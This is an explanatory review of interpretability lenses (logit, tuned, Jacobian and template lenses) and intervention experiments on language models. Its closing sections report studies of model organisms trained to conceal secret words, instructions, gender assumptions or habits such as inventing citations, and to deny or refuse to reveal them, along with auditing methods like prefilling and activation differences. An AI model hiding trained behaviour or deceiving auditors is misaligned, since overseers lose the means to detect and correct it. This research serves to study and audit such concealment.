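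*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that fitting the lens is an extra step compared with the logit lens. Fitting takes fairly little work, though. In Anthropic's tests, ten texts were enough for the fitted lens to beat the other two. Many users can skip this step because two collections on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *jacobian lens* and *jspace lenses*, offer ready-made matrices for open models.

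### Recovering a known intermediate concept

To compare the three lenses, the Anthropic researchers assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew what intermediate concept the model had to work out. The sets covered multi-step facts, associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme planning and typing errors. Each concept was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The researchers looked for it at one chosen position in each prompt.

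A concept counted as recovered at k if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. Each lens's score was the area under the curve of the share of concepts recovered, plotted against k on a logarithmic scale. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the token after the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would tend to show only that.

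This scoring rule is lenient on every lens. The researchers usually examined 25 layers, so recovery at k = 10 could mean finding the right word among as many as 250 entries. They also knew which word to look for, and the score doesn't penalise a lens for the irrelevant words around it. The ranking shows which lens is most likely to include the right concept, but it doesn't measure how often a person who doesn't know the concept would pick it out.

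The rule may also understate how much the Jacobian lens helps in earlier layers. A concept that appears halfway through the model often remains readable later, where the logit lens works better. If both lenses eventually rank it equally high, the rule gives them the same credit.

The researchers also printed the top token at each layer for six example prompts. In one, the model has to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at about the same depths as the Jacobian lens, but in layers less than 58 percent of the way through the model it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent onwards, with "Mars" ranked below it in some layers.

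The other examples were similar. For a mental arithmetic problem, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" before them. For the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and for a face drawn in punctuation marks, the logit lens gave mostly noise throughout, while the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of concepts. The tuned lens predicted the next letter of the protein sequence. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the faults of the logit lens and the tuned lens, so the examples don't show how common those faults are.

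### How the readings change with depth

The researchers also compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text. Their agreement, together with the tests on known concepts, suggests the following picture for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | noise | guesses shaped mainly by a constant | noise |
| 38–58% | mostly noise | expected output | intermediate concepts begin to appear |
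| 62–92% | many of the same concepts as the Jacobian lens | expected output | intermediate concepts |
| Last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

In the first third of the model, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens, but almost all of this advantage came from its constant b, which is the same for every text. When the researchers removed b, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings, so the matrix A had very little effect.

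This strongly supports the doubt about the early guesses at frequent words that Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B with the tuned lens. The two studies used different models, so settling the matter would still require removing the constant in Pythia. It is also possible that A stays near the identity partly because training normally starts there, and not because the early layers need no change of coordinates.

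Between 38 and 58 percent of the model's depth, the average cosine similarity between a token's vectors in the logit lens and the Jacobian lens rose from near zero to about 0.7. The two lenses still gave different top tokens at nearly all positions. Even with a cosine of 0.7, another token can rank first, especially when unrelated tokens have similar vectors. The readings began to match in the next range of layers.

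These results suggest that someone with only the logit lens can trust a meaningful word from the later middle layers more than noise from the earlier ones. The Jacobian lens found concepts at some of the depths where the logit lens gives noise, so the noise doesn't show that there is nothing to read. The researchers call the logit lens very useful in practice and say that it captures much of what their own method does.

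The comparison also measured agreement with the model's next-token distribution, which the tuned lens is trained to match. On this measure the order was reversed, with the tuned lens best at every depth and the Jacobian lens worst through most of the model, behind even the uncorrected logit lens.

Each fitted lens thus did best on the measure its inventors cared about. The tuned lens is the natural choice for estimating when a model's prediction becomes predictable, or for using the sequence of predictions as input to a classifier. Belrose and colleagues used such sequences to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input), often with nearly perfect accuracy. Although the logit lens predicts the output less well than the tuned lens, it is a better starting point for finding a step that the model computes but does not output.

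The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit and tuned lenses as estimating what a model will say next, and the Jacobian lens as aiming to show what the model is computing. But J is an average over other texts, so it shows what an activation would tend to make the model say, and the model may be using that activation differently in the text at hand. When the Anthropic researchers removed or exchanged the directions that each lens assigned to a concept, changing the Jacobian lens's directions affected the answers most, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

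### What the average derivative misses

The Jacobian lens has blind directions of its own. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives them from the singular directions of J, just as one can for the unembedding matrix. If w is a token's output vector, the direction that the lens associates with the token is

j = σ₁(u₁ · w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ · w)v₂ + … + σₙ(uₙ · w)vₙ

Here the v's are directions in the intermediate activation, the u's are the matching directions in the final vector, and each σ measures how strongly J maps a v to its u. If σ is close to zero, the matching v contributes almost nothing to any token's direction, and the lens can't detect content stored along it.

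An average can be close to zero even when the individual effects are large. Suppose a component raises the score of "bank" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, depending on the subject. Its average effect is zero, so the lens leaves it out, even though the model may depend on it in every text.

The average also includes a lot of noise. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the size of the derivatives comes from a small share of position pairs, mainly those where t′ equals t or that involve a few particular positions. The paper proposes using only the pairs with the largest derivatives. This might remove noise but could also make the lens depend more on special positions such as attention sinks.

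A word can rank high in the readout while making up little of the activation. The Anthropic researchers tried to rebuild activations from a few of the lens's token directions, usually 25 or fewer. These combinations never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's rank in the readout with its weight in such a combination and found a rank correlation of only 0.24. In 90.9 percent of activations, the weight was exactly zero.

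*Gathered, Not Admitted* also warns against comparing the size of J between layers. Another network can compute the same function with activations twice as long at one layer, which makes J for that layer half as large. The readout stays the same because the two changes cancel when J multiplies h.

### Concepts that take several tokens

All three lenses rank single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens can show up only in pieces. In a transcript involving blackmail, the Jacobian lens ranked the fragments "black" and "ext" highly. A reader who already suspects blackmail or extortion will recognise them, but "black" could equally be a colour or the start of "blackboard". For a question that required the concept of photosynthesis, the lens could show "phot" at best.

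Anthropic's researchers built the template lens to get around this. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that led up to each word without using it. They recorded the activation at the end of each passage, where the model was about to say the word, and averaged these activations for each word. If m is a word's average, m̄ the average over the other words and C the covariance matrix, the word's template is

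t = (C + λI)⁻¹(m − m̄)

The small number λ keeps the inverse stable. To read an activation, they projected it onto all the templates and ranked the words. The template lens is therefore close to a nearest-neighbour comparison that uses averaged activations as its reference set and corrects for shared offsets and unequal variance.

It returned "blackmail" on the blackmail transcript and "photosynthesis" on the other question. The researchers then tested both lenses on 126 prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens placed one-token concepts in its top ten fairly reliably but did much worse as concepts got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length and was only slightly worse than the Jacobian lens on one-token concepts.

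It also brought back some old problems. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer too early, presumably because the templates come from positions where the model is about to say a particular word. A few words acted as hubs, ranking highly in many transcripts that had no apparent connection to them, and the researchers removed these words from the list. Even at the final layer, the word the model went on to produce was in the top ten only 67 percent of the time. Adding a word to the list takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the lens can only return words on the list.

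Another method, the oracle lens, produces whole phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing". It requires training two additional models, so it takes far more compute than a first reading with the logit lens.

Some concepts are easier to see through a lens because the model's vocabulary has a single token for them. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for several Chinese phrases, including those for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Nanda and two students found these tokens in Jacobian-lens readings of ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of verse, and much less often in readings of Wikipedia articles. They call the finding preliminary. If it holds, models with mostly English vocabularies may represent the same concept but have no single token for a lens to display.

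### Tests outside Anthropic

The main comparison of the three lenses is Anthropic's study of its own method on its own models. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on Claude because its weights are not public, but they can apply the method to open models using the code and test prompts that Anthropic released.

Nanda's group received an early draft and fitted the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 texts. They had to write new test questions for that model. The results for translation and typing errors matched Anthropic's. The scores for associations looked poor, but the group counted them as a success because their test accepted only one word per question and related words ranked well above others. The method at first seemed to work weakly on multi-step facts, but intervening on the final answer turned out to be more effective than intervening on the intermediate concept. The results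 for rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda suggests that the group may have made mistakes or the model may be too weak for these tasks.

He accepts the study's main claims, including that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens. But he expects the Jacobian lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses. Nobody seems to have measured its false-positive rate, which a user would need to know before relying on an unexpected word.

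*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, shows both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave possible next words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers shown, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, followed by words for body parts. The Jacobian lens showed the animal, which the prompt doesn't name, about five layers earlier than the logit lens. This matches Anthropic's account, though it is a single example.

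How much the correction helps depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines looped models, which run the same layers several times. One model was prompted to think of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another looped model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly at every layer, and the Jacobian lens gave it more probability. These readings were picked as characteristic examples, so they illustrate the difference between the models without measuring it.

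On GPT-2, the plain lens may be the better choice. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares how highly the two lenses ranked the correct answer. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested, whether it was fitted with 30 texts or 150. In the early layers, it ranked the answer around 10,000th. Much of this agrees with Anthropic's results, in which the Jacobian lens was also worst at predicting the output. But the post reports that the Jacobian lens also did worse on a task where the theory behind it predicts it should do better, and fitting it with more texts did not change that.

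## Intervention experiments: does the model use what the readout names?

A lens can rank the right concept first even when it is reading something the model doesn't use in its computation, so researchers check its readings with interventions. Some start with a vector whose effect they know and check whether its readout fits that effect. Others start with a word in a readout, change the direction the lens associates with it, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Researchers have mostly found mismatches with the first method and matches with the second.

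### Prompts that spell the wrong instruction

Prompt tuning adapts a language model to a task by training a few extra vectors placed in front of the input, without changing the model's weights. The trained vectors do not have to equal any token's embedding, so the obvious way to read them is to look up the token nearest to each one.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far this reading can diverge from what the prompt does. They chose a target text in advance and trained the prompt vectors p to minimise

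task loss(p) + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L

Here e stands for the token vectors of the target text, L is the text's length in tokens, and γ sets the weight on staying close to the text. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a large γ keeps the vectors very close to those of the text and ruins accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.01. They started training from e and read the finished prompt by taking, at each position, the token whose vector had the highest dot product with the prompt vector.

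The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of training text; none described the task being tested. The table shows averages over all the texts, with three training runs for each.

| Task | Accuracy with ordinary tuning | Accuracy when tuned towards an unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
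|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94 percent between the nearest tokens and the target text usually means one wrong word. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2 percent accuracy, though its nearest tokens were, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated films and read as C++ code that keeps a number within limits. Vectors trained towards a correct description of the task did no better than vectors trained towards irrelevant text; both had a relative loss in accuracy of about 1.5 percent. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent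 in the largest. Training a prompt towards a chosen text worked poorly only when the prompt was very short, at about four tokens.

When the match failed, the word that appeared instead was sometimes related to the task. In two of the film-review prompts, "terrible" replaced a word of the target sentence or a comma in the code.

A nearest-token lookup divides all possible vectors into regions, one per token, and returns only the token whose region contains the vector. If "dog" has the vector (1, 0) and "cat" has (0, 1), then by dot product (3, 2.9) and (3, −40) both read as "dog", although a later layer could treat them very differently. Khashabi and colleagues explain their result by noting that each region contains infinitely many vectors, and that a deep network can turn small differences at its input into large differences at its output.

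This proves that misleading vectors exist, but not that they are common. Khashabi and colleagues trained their vectors to resemble an unrelated text, which ordinary training doesn't reward activations for doing. Their vectors were also inputs, which every layer could still process, rather than activations from the middle of the model. Still, a sensible list of neighbours alone can't show what a vector does, particularly if whoever supplied it had a reason to disguise it. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt's nearest tokens describe a harmless task, but the prompt discriminates against a minority.

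### Contributions that later layers erase

A readout can also mislead without any deliberate disguise. Direct logit attribution, which applies the logit lens to the output of a single attention head or feed-forward block, leaves out the component's indirect effect through later layers. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, showed that this indirect effect can cancel the direct one. In a four-layer transformer, they identified attention heads that consistently remove what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. They interpret this as memory management, in which the model clears directions it no longer needs because the residual stream has limited room.

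In the three-token model from earlier, suppose an early head adds (2, 0, 0), and later heads respond by adding (−1.8, 0, 0). With the normalisation scale held at 1, direct logit attribution gives the early head a score of +2 for "Paris" and the later heads a combined score of −1.8. Deleting the early head lowers the "Paris" logit by only 0.2, because the later heads then have nothing to remove. The early head may have written to that direction for a layer in between to use, even though the scores make it look as if some heads promote "Paris" and others suppress it.

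Both projections are arithmetically correct, but it is a mistake to treat them as the components' effects. Datta and colleagues, for example, claim that late layers suppress correct letter counts, but a component with a negative contribution may only be erasing something that is no longer needed. Dao and colleagues studied a very small model, so their example does not show how much erasure to expect in a large one.

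### Function vectors: steering without a readable answer

If a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, a language model can infer the task and apply it to a new country. A function vector is an attempt to capture the inferred task in a single vector. One averages the activations at the last position over prompts with examples, and subtracts the average over the same prompts without examples:

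FV = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activation h from a prompt without examples (h + α · FV) can make the model perform the task.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared this kind of steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks, including capitals, antonyms, plurals and first letters. Nadaf, an independent researcher, used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and worded each task in eight ways. A task counted as steerable in a model if the steered accuracy exceeded 10 percent. It counted as decodable if, at the best layer, the lens placed the first token of the correct answer in its top ten for more than 10 percent of prompts. Nadaf expected to find answers that the lens could read but steering could not produce. The 72 combinations of task and model came out differently:

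| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| The lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| The lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case was capitals in the base version of Llama. With the best wording, adding the function vector at layer 4 gave 88 percent accuracy, but the lens showed the capital in at most 5.6 percent of prompts at any layer. Nadaf concludes that function vectors steer the model through directions that the unembedding matrix cannot decode.

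The ten cases are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the table compares the model's behaviour when steered with the function vector to lens readings from unsteered runs. Without steering, this Llama model named the right capital only 8 percent of the time. At the last layer the logit lens gives the model's output, so a low score there is expected when the model was not about to answer correctly.

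Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, which is the fairer test. For capitals in the same Llama model, the lens still showed the answer in at most 7.8 percent of prompts at any later layer. This is puzzling, because if steering had made the capital the next token in most prompts, the lens would have to show it at the last layer.

The scoring probably explains the discrepancy. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few generated tokens, usually five, whereas the lens counted as a success only if the answer's first token was among its candidates for the next token. If the model writes a line break or a quotation mark before "Paris", steering could succeed where the lens fails. In the three of the ten cases that involve first letters, the lens was also scored on the letter with no space before it. After "The first letter of apple is", a model would more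 naturally produce the letter with a space, which is a different token.

The same mismatch may explain a difference Nadaf found between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's success rate on object colours from 1.2 to 91.8 percent, while in Llama and Gemma it hardly changed the readings in the disputed cases. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into readable directions in Mistral, but redirect attention or the feed-forward blocks in the other two. Alternatively, the models may simply differ in whether they begin their reply with the answer.

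The counts are also uncertain. One of the ten cases, naming an object's category in the base Llama, had a mean steered accuracy of 8.5 percent. This is below the study's threshold, and the case seems to have qualified because its best wording reached 40 percent. Two of the three opposite cases involve reversing a sentence's sentiment, where the lens only had to choose between positive and negative. Guessing would be right about half the time, well above 10 percent.

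Nadaf tried two stronger ways of reading the unsteered activations. One was a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each entry of the activation separately. It closed one of 14 gaps (the paper gives 14 cases here instead of 10), where it raised the lens's success only from 4.7 to 12.8 percent. Unlike the full tuned lens, this version can't move content from one entry to another, so it will also miss the answer if the middle layers store it in a rotated form.

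The other method was a probe, a small neural network. Nadaf tested it on inputs it had not seen in training and required it to score at least 5 percentage points higher than an identical network trained on shuffled answers. It recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The clearest case was first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the probe had the right letter in its top ten 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent for the control and 8.1 percent for the logit lens. The activation therefore contained the information, either in a form the lens can't read or as a version of the letter that nobody checked for.

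The probe had little chance of succeeding in most of the remaining five cases, which Nadaf describes as invisible to every method tried. Three concern colours, and the task has only about eight of them, so a network that lists them all will nearly always have the right one in its top ten. The control scored between 88 and 99 percent, which left the probe almost no room to do better. A fourth case concerns synonyms, where most test words have answers that never occurred in the probe's training. That problem probably also explains why the probe scored below 10 percent on plurals and past tenses, which the plain logit lens read well in all six models. In the fifth case, first letters in the base Llama, the probe scored 33.1 percent and the control 30.9 percent.

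Projecting the function vectors themselves gives a better argument for Nadaf's conclusion, because a researcher who judged them by their readouts would discard vectors that work. Even vectors that steered a model to more than 90 percent accuracy gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Averaged over each model's tasks, only 0.3 to 3.5 percent of the top fifty tokens were a correct answer to any of the task's questions. The same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it shouldn't be expected to promote a particular answer. It could have promoted capitals in general, but it usually didn't. The vectors for first letters were an exception and mostly promoted single characters. Todd and colleagues had observed much the same in six tasks when they introduced function vectors.

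### Directions on which the tuned lens depends

One can also reverse the procedure and find out which directions matter to a lens, then check whether they matter to the model. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens with a method called causal basis extraction. They define the influence of a direction v as the average change in the lens's reading when they remove v from the activation:

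influence(v) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h without v))

"Without v" means that they replace the activation's component along v with its average over many texts. They search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. This gives a list of directions ordered by how much the lens depends on them. They then remove the same directions from the activation while the model is running and measure how much the model's output changes.

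This experiment tests whether the tuned lens relies on patterns that accompany a prediction but play no part in producing it. It could, because it is trained to predict the model's output, and such patterns would help it do so. Removing them would then change the lens's reading but not the model's output. Belrose and colleagues instead found that the directions with the most influence on the lens also tended to have the most influence on the model.

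The method supports the view that the tuned lens draws on information the model uses for its predictions. It does not attach words to the directions, so it does not show that a word in a middle-layer reading names a step in the computation. Because it starts from what the lens uses, it is also poorly suited to finding directions that the model depends on but the lens does not use.

### Swapping one concept for another

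For individual words, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers took questions with a known intermediate concept and removed the activation's component along the vector that each lens assigns to that concept. On multi-step questions, removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's vector changed the output, but removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed it about twice as much, measured by KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so twice the divergence corresponds to about 1.4 times the change in the logits.

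Removing a direction shows that it matters, but not that it means what its label suggests. A swap is more specific, because it predicts a particular new answer. For two token vectors v₁ and v₂, the researchers write the activation as

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + rest

and exchange c₁ and c₂, leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose "spider" has the vector (1, 0, 0) and "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (5.6, 0.8, 2) is then 5 parts "spider", 1 part "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). After the swap it has 1 part "spider" and 5 parts "ant", which gives (4, 4, 2).

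Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position, it answered "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

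The swap might change the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8". To test this, the researchers compared it with a swap of the answers themselves, applied at different depths. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

Another example bears on whether multilingual models work in English. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered 大 ("big"), and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"), so the model uses the directions that the lens labels in English. The result is also consistent with Wendler and colleagues' proposal that the middle layers hold language-neutral concepts that lie close to English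 tokens, because swapping such concepts would have the same effect.

### How much of a concept the lens captures

A successful swap doesn't show that the lens's direction is special, because any other direction that encodes the same concept might work equally well. To test this, the Anthropic researchers built concept vectors without using the lens. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its best approximation from 16 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The approximation held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

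Researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They then tried to replace its choice with another item by making the swap at every token position. They counted a trial as a success if the new item was among the model's top five predictions.

| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| Pure Jacobian-lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vectors | 59% |
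| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Also holding the relevant lens directions at their original values throughout the model reduced the remainder's success rate from 5 percent to zero.

Some of this large difference arises because the Jacobian lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, and the task was to say a word. The researchers also rescaled all the changes to the same length, so the percentages compare the two parts at equal strength rather than showing how much each contributes at its natural size. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is about √(93/7) ≈ 3.6 times as long as the lens-aligned part. A related experiment partly addresses the concern about rescaling. The researchers inserted a concept into the prompt and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

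Two-step questions are a better test, because the model never has to output the intermediate concept. The researchers used 90 questions and built the concept vectors from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Swapping pure lens vectors changed the answer as predicted in 60 percent of trials, and swapping the lens-aligned parts did so in 61 percent. Swapping the remainders now did so in 28 percent, but this fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values.

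They conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the lens directions. This is plausible, but holding those directions at their original values can also create a conflict, in addition to blocking that route. If the original concept is China and the new one is France, the lens directions still signal China while the remainder signals France. This conflict may account for some of the drop from 28 to 6 percent.

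All these swaps used Claude models, whose weights are not public. In Qwen, Nanda's group had more success intervening on the final answer than on the intermediate concept, so the success rates in Claude may not hold for other models.

### The same word, used in one task and ignored in another

A swap can fail to change the model's output even when the lens shows the right word. The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, followed by different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often across the tasks. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question. The model's answer changed to French when the task was to name the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent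 Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

The model evidently has more than one representation of the language it is reading. The one the lens detects determines its answers to questions about the language, while something else keeps its writing in Spanish. The word "Spanish" in a readout is therefore correct in every case, but it identifies what the model is using only in some cases.

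A lens can also miss information that the model is using. In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the readings, and a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not change where the model broke the lines. When the researchers asked for the line's length instead, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65".

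In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Removing them over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. The model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before, and most predictions on ordinary text changed much less than those on two-step questions. Much of what a model does apparently doesn't depend on the words in its readout.

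The successful swaps therefore do not conflict with the results on tuned prompts and function vectors. The swaps changed a part of the activation that a lens can read, in tasks that depend on that part. Tuned prompts can work through any property of a vector that a nearest-token lookup ignores, and a function vector has to specify an operation, which may have no suitable token. A function vector might still cause later layers to produce concepts that a lens can read, as the remainders of the concept vectors seemed to do. Nadaf's study, which appeared in April 2026, three months before Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, did not test this.

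The choice of prompts also raises the success rate of the swaps. For the two-step questions, the researchers first confirmed that the intermediate concept appeared in the readings. In a broader test, they made the same replacement in several questions about a country, month, animal or number, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and the failures were concentrated where the original concept appeared only weakly in the readings.

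## Tests on models with a planted secret

In Anthropic's swap experiments, the researchers already knew which concept to look for, but someone reading a model's vectors for the first time usually doesn't. The closest test of that situation is to train a model to hold a word, fact or habit that it does not state, then see whether someone who doesn't know the secret can recover it from the readout. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The guesser is usually another language model, because it can repeat the task thousands of times.

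### A word, an instruction and a gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of secret. Copies of Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever saying it, from training examples that did not contain it. Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow a secret instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. The instruction was attached to the user's question in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Other copies of Gemma learned to answer as if every user were a woman, or every user a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender.

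The auditor was a small language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave it a question, the tested model's answer, the top tokens from a middle layer and the kind of secret to look for. It got one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. GPT-4 scored the best of the five by how close it was in meaning to the real instruction. As a control, the researchers also took tokens from the original model, which had no secret.

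| What the auditor received | Word | Instruction (score) | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 42.1% | 23.7 | 51.8% |
| Also logit-lens tokens | 84.0% | 18.5 | 68.2% |
| Also the nearest input tokens, by cosine similarity | 85.1% | 48.8 | 55.7% |
| Also logit-lens tokens from the original model | 19.4% | 13.3 | 51.5% |
| Also the nearest input tokens from the original model | 29.9% | 27.4 | 49.3% |

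Both methods doubled the auditor's success with the secret word. Tokens from the original model did not help, so the useful information came from the training. On the instruction, the nearest input tokens doubled the score, while the logit lens lowered it. Llama 3.3 has separate input and output tables, so the two methods compared the activation with different sets of vectors. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that comparison with the input table can reveal concepts active at the current position, whereas the logit lens favours words likely to come next. The input table would therefore suit an activation in which the model has just decoded part of an instruction.

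For gender, where random guessing is right half the time, the lens improved accuracy moderately. The nearest input tokens sometimes included words for both genders, which misled the auditor. Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features worked best, with 85.4 percent accuracy.

The model was using its secret in these conversations, but when the researchers asked for the secret outright, it mostly refused. The auditor then guessed the word only 1 percent of the time without the lens and 4 percent with it. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without representing the word internally, in which case a lens can't reveal it. The lens still helped a little with the other two secrets, raising the instruction score from 13 to 21 and success on gender from 50 to 66 percent.

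Plain questions therefore failed, but changing the wording often worked. In prefilling, the researchers write the opening of the model's own answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With prefilling, the auditor scored 96 on the instruction and was right about gender 95 percent of the time. Having the model write the user's next message worked slightly better. Neither method recovered the word more than about 7 percent of the time, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Prompting for the word in another language improved the results.

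### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has both versions of a model can subtract one set of activations from the other:

δ = mean(h after training) − mean(h before training)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The planted secrets included false facts, a love of cats, bad advice and hidden words. The researchers used the middle layer and the first five tokens of each of 10,000 samples of ordinary text, most of them unrelated to the secret.

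They read δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token and records the model's predictions. Patchscope gave better results, and 20 to 80 percent of its top twenty tokens were relevant to the training. The relevant tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat-loving model, and "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice.

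GPT-5 then had to describe what each model had learned. It received the tokens from both methods and texts that the model had written while the researchers added δ to its activations. It could also ask both versions of the model a limited number of questions. A grader scored its description from 1 to 5.

| What GPT-5 had | Roughly right (2 or more) | Mostly right (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, no questions | 82% | 24% |
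| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no readings | 39% | 1% |

In this test, the readings worked clearly better than questioning the models, except for the models with a hidden word, whose answers openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game. But the test does not measure the logit lens on its own, and the logit lens was the weaker of the two ways of turning δ into tokens.

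Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why a love of cats shows up even on unrelated text. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can predict the examples better by keeping that subject active all the time. They tested this in three models by setting each activation's component along δ back to its value in the original model. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models, as expected if the component helped only with the training documents. In the third, they got slightly worse, but comparable changes in other directions also made them worse.

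### Habits instead of words

Most behaviours that developers worry about are habits, so there is no single secret word to reveal. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as inventing citations about AI safety or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their habit from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained, by one of two methods, not to confess it.

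The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Adding the logit lens brought little benefit for any type of target model. The best tool raised success to 58.0 percent without looking inside the target. It used a second language model to write many passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

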